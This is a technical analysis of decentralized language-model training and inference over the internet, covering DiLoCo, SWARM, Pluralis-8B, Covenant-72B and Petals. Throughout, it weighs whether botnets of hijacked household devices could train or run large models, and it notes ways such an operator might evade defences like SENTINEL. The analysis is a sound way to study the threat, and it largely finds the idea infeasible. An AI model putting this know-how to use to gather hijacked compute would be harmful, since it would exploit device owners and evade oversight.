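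Differences in speed caused more trouble. The team combined two types of chip, which left the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest, and then added a further 10% of random variation. Waiting for every learner left the chips idle 16% of the time. Without any waiting, the chips stayed busy, but the model's average score dropped from 54.4 to 51.4 on language tests and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tests. A short wait restored both scores to about their original level and still kept all the chips busy.

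A short wait can make up for speed differences of 20 or 30%, but not for the gap between a television box and a gaming PC. Luo and colleagues give faster machines larger batches so that all the machines finish at about the same time, which could make a group of gaming PCs more efficient.

Decoupled DiLoCo also trained a 12-billion-parameter model using eight learners in four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as with all the learners in one data centre, while data parallelism across the same sites was more than ten times slower. The connections were still far better than household ones. In a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model and one-second steps, keeping the chips busy 90% of the time required 104 Gbit/s with data parallelism, 1.7 Gbit/s with Decoupled DiLoCo and 0.43 Gbit/s with 4-bit updates. The lowest figure is 27 times the 16 Mbit/s of a hijacked device.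 A slower processor would take longer over each step and so need less bandwidth, but it would still need at least 80 GB of memory to train that model.

Some results are less favourable. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) applied DiLoCo to nanochat, a small open-source project for building a chatbot. DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism in the main training stage, and the Decoupled DiLoCo team takes this to suggest that later fine-tuning doesn't close such a gap. Google's own method was also slightly worse with 16 learners than with eight. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the average image score fell from 37.6 to 33.6, although the language score stayed the same. The team thinks that larger models and more text would reduce the drop.

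### Memory and bandwidth as separate limits

Home computers have too little memory to train DeepSeek V3 with DiLoCo, although the method would greatly reduce communication time. Exchanging updates every 500 steps would cut Epoch AI's estimate of 5,000 years to about 11, and using 4 bits per value instead of 32 would cut that to about 16 months. Every participant would need a full replica of the model, which would take up 10.7 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, while a gaming PC with one of the largest consumer graphics cards has 24 GB.

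The memory limit for any device is easy to calculate:

1 GB of free memory ÷ 16 bytes per parameter ≈ 60 million parameters

This estimate is slightly high, because a DiLoCo participant also has to keep a copy of the last shared model to calculate how much its own has changed. By the same rule, a card with 12 GB could train a model with about 750 million parameters. Adding devices speeds up training but doesn't raise the limit on model size.

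A television box's processor would limit training far more than its connection. Sending an update for a model with 60 million parameters, about half the size of the smallest GPT-2, takes about a minute at 16 Mbit/s. Training that model on 1.2 billion tokens takes about 4.3 × 10^17 FLOP, which would take one box about 17 months at 20% of its rated speed. A hundred boxes sharing the work could finish in five or six days, before any losses from coordination. One H100 at 40% of its rated speed would take 18 minutes.

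Gaming PCs do better, but their owners may not leave them available for long enough. Suppose an RTX 5070 trains a model with 750 million parameters at 30% of its rated speed, using batches as large as those in the original DiLoCo tests. Each step takes about two minutes, so the 500 steps between updates take nearly 18 hours. Uploading the update takes only 12.5 minutes, or about 1% of the time. But if the PC is available for five hours at a stretch, like the average SETI@home machine, it will usually stop before it finishes the 500 steps.

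A hijacked gaming PC interrupted partway through a round could save its work and continue later, but its update would then be out of date. Exchanging updates every 50 steps would shorten each round to under two hours, and the upload would then add about 12% to the time. Smaller batches would also shorten the rounds. The interval between exchanges has to be long enough to keep uploads from taking up too much of the time, but short enough for the PC to finish a round before its owner interrupts it. A gaming PC leaves some room between these limits.

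SWARM has the opposite strengths. A typical model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Training it takes 112 GB of memory, but a single layer has about 200 million parameters and takes 3.2 GB, so an 8 GB graphics card could hold two layers. In principle, enough such cards could hold a model of any size.

A pipeline is difficult to run over slow connections because it needs a steady flow of data. For every token, a machine in the middle of the chain sends 4,096 values forward and, later, 4,096 gradient values back. At 16 bits per value, that is 16 KB, so a 16 Mbit/s connection can handle about 122 tokens a second. If the machine holds two layers of the model, the arithmetic for that many tokens uses about 1% of the rated speed of an RTX 4060. Sixteen thousand of these cards have the rated speed of nearly 500 H100s, but in such a pipeline they would do about as much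 arithmetic as five H100s at full speed. This calculation leaves out failures and the averaging of gradients between machines with the same layers.

According to Epoch AI, a method from the company Pluralis Research called Protocol Models makes the activations up to 100 times smaller by restricting what each layer can pass on. With the full reduction, a card on a home network would again be limited mainly by its own speed. Pluralis has used the method to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

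Epoch AI lists two projects that split models differently, by placing the experts of a mixture-of-experts model (small networks that each process some of the tokens) on different machines. This also reduces the memory each machine needs, though the model's shared parts must still be stored somewhere and kept up to date.

Epoch AI is optimistic that bandwidth won't limit decentralized training any time soon, and that good engineering can handle mixed and unreliable hardware. The experiments mostly support this for participants with large graphics cards, or several of them. But in most of the largest recent botnets, the devices have only a television box's memory and a household uplink.

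### Experiments aimed at small devices

Some researchers want to train models on edge devices, meaning equipment outside data centres such as phones, home computers and small local servers. Two papers from 2026 describe methods intended for this, but neither method was tested on phones or television boxes.

Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million parameters, and a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on graphics processors at several universities. Each site trained its own copy of the model, periodically sent its changes to a cloud server and downloaded the combined model. The sites initiated all connections to the server, so firewalls that block incoming traffic didn't interfere. Training was stable over real internet connections. However, university machines have much more memory than household devices, and each site could use several processors together.

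By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, a phone with 4 GB of free memory could train a model of about 250 million parameters, somewhat smaller than GPT-2 Medium.

In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026), of the startup Spheroid Labs, tried to remove the memory limit without creating a pipeline's constant traffic. Their method divides a model into blocks of layers and trains each block separately to recover the correct answer from a scrambled version. Different blocks train on different amounts of scrambling, and the finished model runs them in order from most scrambling to least.

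Each block has its own task, so a machine can train one block without waiting for results from the others. The machine needs memory only for that block and sends updates only occasionally, so BlockTrain combines the main advantages of SWARM and DiLoCo.

The best model reached a loss of 1.359, close to the roughly 1.32 of an ordinary model trained on the same text. Each worker used a few gigabytes of graphics memory. But the model was tiny, with 12 layers, and it predicted one character at a time instead of the longer tokens that language models normally use. The parameters and optimizer data for all three blocks would have taken up only about 0.6 GB, so the model didn't need to be split. The test also ran on A100s, which are data-centre chips. Splitting the same number of layers into more and smaller blocks made the results worse, which suggests the method would work less well on devices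 that could hold only a very small block.

Toth and Oprisa also simulated poor connections by setting a deadline for each round and discarding updates that arrived late. When 90% of updates arrived in time, the loss was 2.151, close to the 2.100 with perfect connections. When 42% did, it rose to 2.595. In the simulation of bad home connections, no updates arrived in time and the model learned nothing, ending with a loss of 5.638.

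Longer deadlines helped but slowed training. In a later set of simulations, a deadline that 86% of updates met gave almost the same loss as perfect connections (1.913 compared with 1.910), but each run took nearly five times as long. With bad home connections and a loose deadline, 36% of updates arrived in time, the loss was 2.455, and training took more than ten times as long.

Training worked in a small test over the public internet, where three machines lowered the loss from 5.580 to 1.811 while exchanging about 15 GB of data. A single device could upload that much in a little over two hours at 16 Mbit/s, so a home connection could handle it. However, the three machines were rented servers with data-centre chips, and all stayed online until the end.

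## Open training runs over the internet and the hardware they used

Several groups have trained models with billions of parameters over the public internet, but on machines far more powerful than a television box. Pluralis-8B, from mid-2026, had the lowest entry requirements of the three runs compared below. Each participant needed a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, plus 80 GB of main memory and a 200 Mbit/s connection. A television box has 1 to 4 GB of memory in total.

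Ten million television boxes have a combined rated speed of about 485 H100s, while INTELLECT-1, the earliest of the three runs, never had more than 112. Memory and network speed are larger barriers than total speed, because every machine has to hold its share of the model and exchange data fast enough to keep up with the others.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | Published March 2026 | May–June 2026 |
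| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Total computation | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | About 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Participants over the whole run | 30 contributors | At least 70 | 330 machines |
| Participants at one time | Up to 14 servers | 16.9 on average | About 60 machines, plus Pluralis's own |
| Smallest machine | Eight H100s, 640 GB | Eight B200s, about 1,440 GB | One 24 GB card and 80 GB of main memory |
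| Connection | 500–4,000 Mbit/s | Reported as 500 Mbit/s down, 110 up | At least 200 Mbit/s down |
| Time lost to communication | 4–17% | 5.5% | Contributors' cards idle about half the time |

### Runs on eight-chip servers

The startup Prime Intellect organized INTELLECT-1. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes how 30 companies and individuals lent it servers with eight H100s each. The run began with four servers and lasted 42 days. At 38% of their rated speed, the peak of 112 H100s could have finished in under 17 days, so participation must have been well below the peak for much of the run.

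Each server trained its own replica with DiLoCo for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then exchanged updates with the others at 8 bits per value. The exchange took a median of 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when some were in Europe and Asia. The servers spent 96% of their time training in the first case and 83% in the last. A hijacked device would need at least 83 minutes to send one such update over its 16 Mbit/s uplink, more than twice as long as the training between exchanges.

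Even these connections were unreliable. A fast link would sometimes slow down for no apparent reason, so the software kept measuring speeds and changing the order in which servers passed data along.

The run also depended on servers staying for days. A new one joined only every few days, and the others stopped training while it downloaded the model, which took 30 to 60 minutes. When four of twelve servers dropped out at once, the team went back to an earlier saved copy of the model. If a network paused like this for each new machine and gained one every few minutes, it would never get any training done.

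INTELLECT-1 was about as good as older models trained in one place on the same amount of text. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-7B, which also trained on a trillion tokens, scored 35.1%, and Llama 2 7B, which trained on twice as many, scored 45.3%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3% and LLaMA-7B scored 78.2%. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1's overall ability is similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model from around the same time that was trained with a similar amount of computation.

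Covenant-72B was much larger. It was permissionless, so anyone could join, but each participant needed a server with at least eight B200s, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, training 72 billion parameters takes 1,152 GB of memory, and eight B200s have about 1,440 GB. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues report in *Covenant-72B* (2026) that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates.

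The exchange was short because each participant sent only one in 64 of the values in its update. Each value took up 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. This made the update more than 146 times smaller than a full one at 32 bits per value:

72 billion ÷ 64 × 14 bits ≈ 2 GB

The reported link speeds are too slow for this figure. Uploading 2 GB at 110 Mbit/s takes 143 seconds, about twice the time reported for the whole exchange, and downloading 20 such updates at 500 Mbit/s takes more than ten minutes. The numbers would roughly agree if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster. Covenant-72B is therefore weak evidence that a model of this size can train over ordinary home connections, and the memory it needs is a separate obstacle.

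Participation was lower than planned. The system could use up to 20 updates per round but averaged 16.9, and the team had to extend its training schedule to get through all the text.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above Llama 2 70B (65.6%) and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project (65.5%). Both of those models were trained in data centres on more text. Covenant-72B did slightly worse than both on HellaSwag. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the three models were trained on different data and Covenant-72B finished its training on higher-quality text. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. Still, these results make it unlikely that low-communication training greatly reduces model quality when every participant has a powerful server.

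Other runs have gone less well. Lidin and colleagues also tested a version of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that approved participants trained over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing among four answers.

### A run on single graphics cards

Pluralis Research has tried to include smaller machines by splitting the model between them. It trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network called Node0. In that run, the machines had to finish exchanging compressed gradients before every training step, so slow connections were a serious bottleneck.

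The Pluralis-8B run removed this wait. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it, which resembles SWARM. The model had seven pipeline stages, and each contributor's machine held one of the five middle stages, each containing four of the model's 32 layers. Machines with the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps while they kept training. Pluralis also used a version of its Protocol Models method to shrink the data passing between stages by the full factor of 100.

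Pluralis ran the model's first and last stages on its own machines, which had fast and stable connections. It also ran four machines alongside the contributors' in each middle stage. Only Pluralis machines calculated the averages, so that a departing contributor couldn't spoil them for everyone else.

The 330 contributed machines were powerful by household standards. About 55% had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, the most expensive gaming cards of their generations. The rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. The median machine had 504 GB of main memory and a download speed of 703 Mbit/s. Gaming PCs usually have 16 or 32 GB of memory, so most of these machines were probably servers or workstations, even when they had gaming cards.

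The machines, including Pluralis's own, had a combined rated speed of about 40 H100s. The first and last stages accounted for 30% of this. If Pluralis used the same cards in the middle stages as it apparently used in the first and last, outside contributors supplied the equivalent of about 18 H100s.

For each unit of rated speed, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model, which is good for machines spread over the internet. At that rate, about 25 H100s in a data centre, or a little over three eight-chip servers, could have kept up with it, so the total amount of computation was small.

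Much of the loss came from waiting. A contributor's card typically computed for 276 milliseconds and then waited 139 milliseconds for more data, and cards in the middle stages were busy only 42 to 50% of the time. Some of this idle time was deliberate, because Pluralis kept spare capacity in those stages in case contributors left.

Delay mattered more than link speed, which made no difference once a machine met the 200 Mbit/s minimum. Data returned to a coordinating program after every stage, so a machine far from that program spent longer waiting. Machines with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, although they also tended to have slower cards.

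Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times in about five weeks. The average stay was about three days, calculated by dividing the total time contributors were present by the number of joins. When many contributors left at once, around step 40,000, the model's error rose, then fell back within a few thousand steps.

Pluralis-8B coped with departures much better than INTELLECT-1 did, but new machines took a long time to become useful. A new machine downloaded a saved copy of its stage, which was usually out of date. It then spent 400 steps catching up with the other machines' parameters and 100 more preparing its optimizer before its work counted in full. At about 50 seconds a step, this took almost seven hours, which is longer than the average SETI@home computer stayed available.

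The model's final training loss was 2.41. A comparison run on a dedicated cluster, which Avraham and colleagues stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, had a slightly lower loss at the same point. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison measures only the damage from slow, unreliable machines. Compression could also have raised the loss, but in a smaller test with about a billion parameters, models with and without it had almost identical losses.

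### How a television box compares

A television box falls short of even the smallest machine in Pluralis-8B on every measure. Each middle stage had about 900 million parameters, judging by how much data the machines exchanged when they averaged. Training one stage therefore takes about 14.5 GB of memory, at 16 bytes per parameter. Even one of the stage's four layers takes 3.6 GB, more than a typical box's total memory.

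The box's processor is also too slow, so thinner slices wouldn't solve the problem. At 20% of its rated speed, a box with enough memory would take about ten minutes to train one layer on a single passage of 4,096 tokens. The whole network processed 2,048 such passages every 50 seconds.

Avraham and colleagues used the billion-parameter model again to test how large a difference in speed between machines their method could handle. Training stayed close to normal when the fastest machines did about ten times as much work as the slowest. By comparison, an RTX 5070 is about 1,300 times as fast as a television box.

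Slow connections are a further obstacle. In simulations, machines failed to complete their averaging rounds more often at 50 and 100 Mbit/s than at 200 Mbit/s, so Pluralis set the minimum at 200. A hijacked device with 16 Mbit/s would have less than a tenth of that. A slower processor needs less data per second, but it still has to finish each exchange before the other machines move on.

Most gaming PCs would have failed the entry test too, because few have a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and many of those that do would not have 80 GB of main memory. These requirements were specific to one model and one piece of software, so a smaller model could train on weaker PCs. But the smallest machine known to have done useful work in these three runs was a high-end workstation.

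Larger models would widen the gap. As a model grows, its computation grows faster than its communication (the square-cube law), so the two are easier to overlap, but this helps only machines that can hold the model's layers. Larger layers need more memory, so small devices are even less able to hold them.

### Runs in which most machines only generate text

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, divides the work differently. The model generates answers to many problems, a program scores them, and the training machines adjust the parameters to make the better answers more likely. Most participants only have to run the model and send back text.

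INTELLECT-2, another Prime Intellect run, used more than 800 machines to generate answers for a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, these machines supplied four times as much computation as the ones doing the training. The machines generating answers could use a copy of the model that was a few updates old, so they didn't have to wait for each update.

This suits scattered machines much better than ordinary training does, because answers are small and each machine can work independently. But the generating machines still need access to the whole model, and 32 billion parameters take up 16 GB even at half a byte each. They also have to download new parameters regularly. A television box could generate answers only with a very small model.

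### Strangers who send bad results

Anyone who joins a permissionless run can send wrong results, either accidentally because of a hardware fault or deliberately to sabotage the model or collect a reward without doing the work. Covenant-72B paid its participants through a blockchain, so cheating could be profitable.

A scoring system called Gauntlet decided which updates to use. A validator program applied a participant's update to the model and measured how much better the model predicted a small sample of text. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. If the model improved more on the other text, the participant had probably copied somebody else's update, and its score fell.

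Testing every update this way would take too long, so the validator tested some participants in each round and kept a running ranking of all of them. It also scaled updates to a similar size, which stopped any one participant from dominating the average.

These precautions used some of the available computing power. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but only 16.9 of the updates went into the model. The unused 31% included rejected updates and updates from spare participants kept ready to replace anyone who left.

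Scoring whole updates doesn't work in a pipeline, where each machine's output is the next machine's input. A wrong value from an early stage can grow as it passes through later ones, and a later machine that computed correctly may then appear to have caused the error.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposed placing trusted machines between the stages to check the data that passes through. Each trusted machine keeps a running average of recent values and flags results that differ too much from it. When it finds a bad result, it alerts the later trusted machines so that they don't flag the participants after it for the same error. A participant is banned immediately for an extreme result, or after five smaller violations.

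The method worked in tests with up to 176 machines and models of up to 4 billion parameters. It caught most of the attacks that did serious damage, but weaker ones sometimes went undetected. It also uses much less computing power than having a second machine repeat every calculation, which would take half of the network's capacity.

But SENTINEL requires the checking machines and those that run the first and last stages to be honest. Every other machine must also behave honestly during an initial period, when the system learns what normal values look like. After that, fewer than half of the machines in each stage may be malicious.

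Hijacked devices would make these conditions hard to meet. Their owners may restart them or remove part of the malware, and an overheating processor can produce errors without anyone interfering. Security researchers also run infected devices to study botnets and could change the results those devices send. The operator could not assume that the first devices to join were honest.

A defender could also pose as many devices. With enough of them in one pipeline stage, the defender could break SENTINEL's assumption of an honest majority. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) examines a similar threat to open runs, in which one attacker poses as several participants and keeps rejoining under new identities, and so could gradually collect every part of the model.

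Trusted machines could catch some of this interference, but the operator would have to supply them, and they could be seized, as happened to the control servers of botnets that were shut down. Repeating calculations on several devices would reduce the need for trusted machines but use up half the capacity or more.

Faulty machines can slow training even if they don't send false results. Avraham and colleagues deliberately made machines fail during averaging and found that training slowed sharply when fewer than about 85% of the expected participants completed a round. It recovered once the failing machines were gone. A network of household devices would need to remove unreliable devices quickly, which might leave it with few.

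### Growth and the gap to the frontier

Decentralized training grew quickly until the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the computation used in such runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year. The largest frontier runs still used about 1,000 times as much computation in December 2025. If both trends had continued, decentralized runs would have caught up in about five and a half years.

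The published runs of 2026 have fallen behind that trend. Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralized runs of 2025 used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so another 20-fold increase would have meant a run of about 10^25 FLOP by now. Covenant-72B used slightly less than the largest 2025 runs, and Pluralis-8B used about a fifteenth as much as Covenant-72B.

If the largest frontier runs now use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, as an extrapolation of their trend suggests, the gap between them and the largest public decentralized run has grown to roughly 10,000-fold. Someone may be working on a larger decentralized run that isn't public yet, but it would have to use ten times as much compute as Covenant-72B to bring the gap back to its 2025 level.

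Open projects with access to a data centre are also ahead of those training over the internet. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on donated hardware that was due to finish its main training on December 1. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token. Training it on the planned 18 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. Prime Intellect used a centralized set-up for INTELLECT-3, the successor to its two decentralized runs.

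Epoch AI put the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s of useful work, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. The gap may have been larger. The run's batch sizes and timings imply only about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s with 20 participants, which would make the gap nearly 4,000-fold. Epoch AI's estimate may be higher because the network included machines that the run didn't use. However, Epoch AI also says that today's largest networks could grow 30-fold before matching Folding@home's peak, which again implies about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

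Epoch AI's upper estimate, based on a comparison with Bitcoin, is 3,000-fold growth. Combined with longer runs, that would let decentralized projects use up to 5,000 times as much computation as in 2025, still slightly below the estimated frontier of late 2026. Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralized training to catch up this decade, mainly because it doubts that these projects can gather enough hardware.

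## Experiments in running models across scattered machines

Scattered machines can run a trained model much more easily than they can train one, because running it requires them to exchange only a few kilobytes per token. But each machine in the chain adds a delay. A trillion-parameter model spread over 500 television boxes would take about 25 seconds per token if each box took 50 milliseconds to send data to the next.

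Devices that each run a whole model avoid this delay. A television box can hold only a very small model. Phones and gaming PCs can run much better ones, and the best model that now runs on a phone scores close to the leading models of late 2025 on at least one programming test.

### The memory-bandwidth limit

Because a processor reads every active parameter once per token, its speed for one user has a simple upper limit:

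tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active parameters

A television box running a billion-parameter model can generate at most ten tokens a second. An RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, can read 1,008 GB a second from that memory. A 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 GB at half a byte per parameter, so the card can generate at most 67 tokens a second.

The television box would probably fall well short of its limit, because its processor is slow too. Each token takes about two billion operations, and the box does 9.6 billion a second at 20% of its rated speed, enough for about five tokens. It would also be slow to start, because a model has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything. A 1,000-token prompt, about a page and a half of text, would take three and a half minutes.

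Tests on ordinary PCs roughly fit the formula. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026), a study of medical language models, ran a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits without a graphics card. A desktop processor from 2022 produced 2.36 tokens a second, and a laptop processor from 2018 produced 0.62. The formula gives a limit of 3.7 tokens a second for a PC that reads 50 GB a second. The first token took 18 seconds on the desktop and 85 on the laptop. These speeds suit work that can run overnight. A model with 2 billion parameters reached 19.4 tokens a second on the desktop, which is fast enough for conversation.

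*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calculates that Apple's M4 Max, a chip for high-end laptops and desktops, could run a 70-billion-parameter model at 10 or 11 tokens a second. An H100 could generate about 90 a second for one user.

### How Petals splits a model

Petals runs a trained model as a pipeline over the internet. Volunteers used it to run BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Petals* that BLOOM would need 44 graphics cards with 8 GB of memory each if every parameter were stored in two bytes. Storing each parameter in one byte cut this to 22 cards and halved the number of times data had to cross the internet.

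Each volunteer's computer acts as a server and holds a block of consecutive layers. The user runs a client program, which converts text into the numbers that the first layer takes as input. The client measures the delay to different servers and looks for the fastest chain that covers every layer. It then sends the converted prompt to the first server, which runs its layers and passes the results to the next server. When the last server has finished, the client picks the next token and sends it through the chain to get the one after that.

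Each server also keeps a cache of what its layers calculated for earlier tokens, so it only has to process the newest one. This cache is lost if the server leaves, so the client keeps a copy of the inputs to each part of the chain. When a server leaves, the client finds another with the same layers and sends it those inputs. The new server then recalculates the missing cache, without the other servers having to repeat any work.

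As in SWARM, servers move to the layers with the least capacity. To allow this, each server announces which layers it holds and how fast it runs them.

### Speed and failures in the Petals tests

*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of Petals with BLOOM, stored at 8 bits, and Llama 2 70B, stored at 4 bits. The table gives the speed for one user with 128-token sequences and the round-trip delay between machines.

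| Model | Hardware | Connection | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3 servers, one T4 each | 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3 servers, one T4 each | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1.57 |
| BLOOM-176B | 3 A100s in one server | Direct links between chips | 2.46 |
| BLOOM-176B | 3 servers, one A100 each | 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.66 |
| BLOOM-176B | 3 servers, one A100 each | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1.23 |
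| BLOOM-176B | 12 simulated servers | 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.24 |
| BLOOM-176B | 12 simulated servers | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 0.57 |
| BLOOM-176B | 14 real servers in Europe and North America | 100–1,000 Mbit/s | 0.83 |

The 14 real servers belonged to individuals and university laboratories, and most had gaming or workstation graphics cards. Together they ran BLOOM slowly, at 0.83 tokens a second, but a single graphics card that had to keep fetching the model's layers from main memory could generate at most 0.18 tokens a second.

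Bandwidth made little difference for one user. With three A100s, cutting it from 1,000 to 100 Mbit/s lowered output only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens a second. A model as wide as GPT-3 sends about 24 KB per token from one server to the next, and a hijacked device with a 16 Mbit/s uplink would take about 12 milliseconds to send that.

Delay mattered much more. Comparing the rows with short and long delays shows that a 100-millisecond round trip added roughly 70 to 80 milliseconds per token for each server in the chain, so the chain of 12 simulated servers lost more than half its speed, while the chain of three servers lost about a quarter to a third.

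Borzunov and colleagues tested how Petals handles failures by running a smaller version of BLOOM, with 7.1 billion parameters, on four graphics cards in one computer. They made a fixed share of the transmissions between cards fail while the model processed 1,024 tokens. With no failures, Petals ran at 10.7 tokens a second, while a method that restarts from the beginning whenever a server fails ran at 15.5. When one transmission in 1,000 failed, Petals ran at 7.8 tokens a second and the other method at 0.5. When one in 100 failed, Petals ran at 2.2 and the other method didn't finish within an hour.

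Household computers would probably fail less often than that. If a chain of 22 computers produced 0.83 tokens a second, and each computer was available for five hours at a time, like the average SETI@home machine, one would leave about every 14 minutes, or once in 15,000 transmissions. In the tests, Petals lost no measurable speed even at one failure in 10,000 transmissions, but the replacement cards already had the layers they needed. A household network would need spare devices already loaded with every part of the model, or each replacement would first have to download several gigabytes.

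### Newer systems for the internet and the home

Researchers have since made split models faster, mainly by sending less data and using fewer machines. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, first measured where Petals loses time. They ran a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on three RTX 5090s in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Moving data between the sites took 57% of the time.

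BloomBee, the researchers' own system, divides the conversations into groups, so that a card can work on one group while results for another are in transit. It also compresses the results without losing information. On simulated 20 Mbit/s connections, the three cards produced 67 tokens a second across 32 conversations, 1.76 times as many as with Petals. Each conversation got about two tokens a second. At half a byte per parameter, the same model would fit on any one of the cards, which could then run it alone.

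Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference, helped BloomBee only on a 45,000 Mbit/s network and slowed it down at 500 Mbit/s and below. In this method, a small model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This saves time in a data centre, but over the internet every guess adds to the data that each server must send.

*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides each copy of a model among as few cards as possible and uses the remaining cards for more copies. The copies don't need to communicate with each other, so each one adds to the total output. Tong and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on seven gaming cards and handled up to 3.6 times as many requests as an earlier system. The cards were in separate data centres with an average delay of only 10 milliseconds, so the test is weak evidence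 of how the system would perform over home connections.

Delays are shorter still within one home. *Prima.cpp* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) linked an old Mac, a gaming laptop, a desktop with an RTX 2080 Ti and a phone over Wi-Fi, with delays of 3 to 7 milliseconds. Together they ran a 70-billion-parameter model at about 1.5 tokens a second, fetching some of it from disk, compared with 0.1 tokens a second for the desktop alone. For models of up to 14 billion parameters, the software used only the desktop, because it was faster without the other devices.

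Li and colleagues also tested a program that splits every layer among the devices instead of giving each device whole layers. An 8-billion-parameter model split this way needed 64 exchanges between devices for each token. It took more than a second per token, compared with 15 milliseconds on the desktop alone.

Different machines can also do different stages of the work. In *Import AI 432*, Clark describes a test by the company Exo Labs in which an Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop with a fast processor, processed the prompt and a Mac Studio, which has faster memory, generated the answer. Together they were 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone on an 8,192-token prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. But the DGX Spark had to send its cache to the Mac, about 1.1 GB for this model and prompt. A hijacked device would need about nine minutes to upload that at 16 Mbit/s.

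### A trillion parameters on 500 television boxes

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB at half a byte each, so television boxes with 1 GB free would have to share it among at least 500. If each box took 50 milliseconds to pass its results to the next, the delays would add up to:

500 × 0.05 seconds = 25 seconds per token

A 300-token answer, a little over 200 words, would take more than two hours. That estimate is optimistic, because each server in the Petals tests added 70 to 80 milliseconds when the round trip took 100 milliseconds. At that rate, 500 boxes would take 35 to 40 seconds per token.

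Each box would also take about 0.4 seconds to run its two billion parameters at 20% of its rated speed. If the model used all its parameters for every token, the calculations would take 208 seconds, bringing the total to nearly four minutes. A mixture-of-experts model that used about 5.5% of its parameters for each token, the same share as DeepSeek V3, would need 11 or 12 seconds of calculation, for a total of about 37 seconds.

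Five hundred boxes would have no memory left for the caches, so the chain would need more. If each box stayed available for five hours at a time, one of the 500 would leave every 36 seconds on average. Television boxes may stay on longer, but the chain would still need many spares.

The problem is mostly the small memory of each machine, because splitting a model across more machines adds more network delay. *Cascadia* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters held in the memory of eleven AI PCs. If eleven such PCs were in different homes, 50-millisecond delays between them would add about half a second per token. Twenty-one gaming cards with 24 GB each could hold the same model, but if they were also in different homes, their delays would add up to about one second per token.

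Mixture-of-experts models also allow the boxes holding one layer's experts to work at the same time. *MoEless* (2026) explains that each layer then needs two exchanges, one to send tokens to the right experts and one to collect the results. A model with 61 layers, like DeepSeek V3, would need 122 exchanges per token, or about six seconds at 50 milliseconds each. That is four times faster than the chain of 500, but a 300-token answer would still take half an hour, and each exchange would have to wait for the slowest box involved.

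### Why batching raises only the total

Batching means handling several conversations together, so that one pass through the parameters serves them all. In Borzunov and colleagues' tests on eight A100s, BLOOM produced 4.18 tokens a second for one conversation, a total of 31.3 for eight and a total of 100.6 for 32. Going from one conversation to 32 raised total output 24-fold, while the speed of each conversation fell by only about a quarter, to 3.1 tokens a second.

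Batching can't speed up a single conversation because the model can't start on a token until it has generated the one before it. In a chain of devices, each device can process other conversations while it waits, but every token still has to pass through the whole chain.

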